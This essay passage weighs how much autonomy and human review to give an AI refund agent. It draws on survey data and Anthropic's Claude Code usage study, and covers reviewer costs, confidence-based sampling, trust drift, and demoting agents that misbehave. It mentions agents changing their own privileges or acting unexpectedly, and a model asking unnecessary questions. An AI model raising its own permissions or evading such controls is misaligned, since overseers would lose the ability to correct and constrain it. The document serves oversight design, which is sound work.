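The agent's error rate therefore has to fall by more than half before the retailer can make this change without losing more money to errors. To prove that it has, the retailer could require 351 new cases without a mistake, but an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only a 17% chance of passing. A fairer test would be to sample 200 decisions a month for a year and pass the agent if staff found no more than 12 errors in the 2,400.

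The formula also treats every error that staff detect as one they can correct. If they review refunds after the money has gone, they may learn about a mistake without recovering the $50. The table therefore puts the 10% review inside the four-hour hold.

So far the calculation has left out the reviewers' wages. Each six-minute review costs $4. At a 2% error rate, it prevents an average loss of

0.02 × 0.60 × $50 = $0.60

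Reviewing all 10,000 refunds would therefore cost $40,000 a month and save $6,000. If staff also take six minutes to decide a refund themselves, the agent would save no labour. Even a one-minute review costs about $0.67, slightly more than it saves, and a hurried reviewer would probably catch fewer errors.

This objection to heavy checking is serious, but it applies mainly to routine decisions where mistakes cost little. With the same error and catch rates, a six-minute review pays for itself once a mistake costs more than about $333. A hospital or a bank may have much more at stake in each decision. Full review can also be worth the cost during a trial, when it gives the retailer information as well as preventing losses.

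Choosing which refunds to review can prevent more losses than picking them at random, for the same labour. Suppose half of the agent's errors fall in the 10% of requests where its confidence is lowest. Staff who review those 1,000 requests will see 100 errors and catch 60, which leaves a loss of $7,000 instead of $9,400. Reducing the loss to $4,000 would then require an overall error rate of about 1.1%, rather than 0.85%, provided the errors stayed as concentrated. How well this works depends on how reliably the agent's confidence predicts its errors, which varied widely between the systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested.

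Some companies already combine the two methods. Pan and colleagues describe teams that use a model judge to score each response, send the doubtful ones to experts, and review a random sample of the rest. The random sample catches few errors, but without it nobody would learn that the judge had started making mistakes with high confidence.

### How much autonomy people grant in practice

Most of the business agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 had little freedom. Of the 60 people who reported step counts, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said it took fewer than five. Of the 31 people who said how they checked results, 74% used human review, the most common method, and 52% used model judges.

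The interviews support the same conclusion. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox. The teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control.

These percentages are rough, since 74% of 31 people is only 23. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through AI events and their own professional networks, and warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved a lot since 2025.

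Anthropic's February 2026 study suggests that individual users loosen control as they gain experience. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

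Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic compared API tasks of different difficulty. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Across all tasks, 73% of calls seemed to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

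The study has several limits:

- Claude classified the API calls, and it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the 87% and 67% as upper bounds.
- The API data consist of single tool calls, so Anthropic couldn't follow a whole task or see whether someone checked the result later. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests.
- Software development accounted for nearly half of the API calls, and customer service for only a few percent.
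- Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users discovering the setting.

People who disliked the agent probably also stopped using it before their 750th session. The experienced group may therefore have been more trusting from the start, in which case experience changed people less than it appears from the figures.

### Calibrated trust or drift

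Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Their interruptions rose, but would probably have fallen if they had stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On this reading, users checked less because the agent had become more reliable.

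Claude also did some of the checking by asking for clarification. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

The same figures could also reflect a drift towards less checking. People interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupted fewer than 10% of turns. People were also less involved in complex tasks, although the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed found that errors were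 more common in more complex tasks.

Each reading is probably true of some users. The rise in interruptions is evidence that many experienced users were still watching, but none of these figures measures how many mistakes they caught. Anthropic also acknowledges that programmers can test an agent's work unusually easily, and that the change may look different where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Refunds are somewhere in between, because a program can confirm the amount and the card but not whether the customer received a broken kettle.

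The retailer can tell which reading fits its staff by comparing the review rate with the measured error rate for each kind of request. If staff now check fewer late returns, and errors on late returns have fallen from 3% to 0.5%, the change looks justified. If they also check fewer damage claims, where the error rate is still 3%, they have probably just become used to the agent. The retailer can also see whether staff check more after a bad month, as people whose trust follows the evidence will.

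### What a good record can't show

An agent's record can be misleading, even though promoting an agent on its record seems fair and is much like how organisations treat new employees.

A record on easy cases says little about hard ones. Suppose the agent handles 95% of requests with an error rate of 0.5%, and staff handle the other 5%, which are disputed. After a year the agent has an excellent record, and the manager lets it decide everything. If it gets 20% of the disputed requests wrong, its overall error rate rises to

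0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 1.5%

This is three times the rate it was promoted on, although the agent hasn't changed. The retailer should therefore promote it separately for each kind of request, and use shadow mode to build a record on disputed claims before the agent decides any. Higher limits may also attract fraudsters who ignored the agent when it could pay only $30 but take an interest once it can pay $400.

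A new model can make much of the agent's record irrelevant, because a different system made the old decisions. This is a problem for any rule that depends on a long record. If the retailer changes its model every six months, the agent will never complete the year of samples needed to show a 0.85% error rate. IMDA suggests a full governance review after a model update or a change in autonomy, and a lighter one after small changes to a prompt. Given Anthropic's trouble with its word limit, even the lighter review should include a proper test.

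The retailer doesn't have to start from nothing, though. Its record still shows whether the order data, spending caps and reviewers work. The record also contains several thousand past requests with known answers. Staff can run the old and new models on these in a day, then concentrate on the requests where the two disagree. The new model should draft decisions for approval until it passes the release test on fresh requests.

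Rare disasters are a harder problem, because an agent can have a perfect record until the first one. By the 3/n rule, a year of 120,000 decisions without a disaster shows only that the rate is probably below one in 40,000. At the same volume, that still allows three disasters in the following year. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a clean record of any length allows about three disasters in the next period of the same length.

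Three wrong $100 payments a year would hardly matter, but three leaks of the customer database might ruin the retailer. The agent's record can therefore justify raising its spending limit, but not giving it access to the whole database. To prevent harm on that scale, the retailer has to rely on permissions that make the action impossible. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, takes this approach. According to IMDA, it grades its agents on five levels of agency and reviews the higher levels more strictly. Because it considers monitoring alone insufficient, it is building software to enforce its policies while the agents run before it enables the highest levels.

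### Taking authority back

The retailer should be able to withdraw authority much faster than it grants it. ASD recommends automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and advises organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges. If the refund agent pays the wrong person, the software can immediately return it to only drafting refunds, and the manager can investigate afterwards.

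Ordinary errors warrant a slower response. The monthly alarm described earlier goes off by chance in about 5% of normal months. If every alarm led to a demotion, a sound agent would have a 46% chance of losing its authority at least once in a given year. Staff should check more decisions from the same month before demoting the agent, and the retailer can lower the spending limit or lengthen the hold in the meantime.

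Demotion also has to be practical. Reviewing every refund would take about 1,000 hours a month, or roughly six full-time employees, and the retailer may no longer have those staff. It can reduce the burden by withdrawing only the permission involved in the failure. If the agent starts approving false claims about one model of kettle, staff can take over those refunds that afternoon while the agent continues with the rest.
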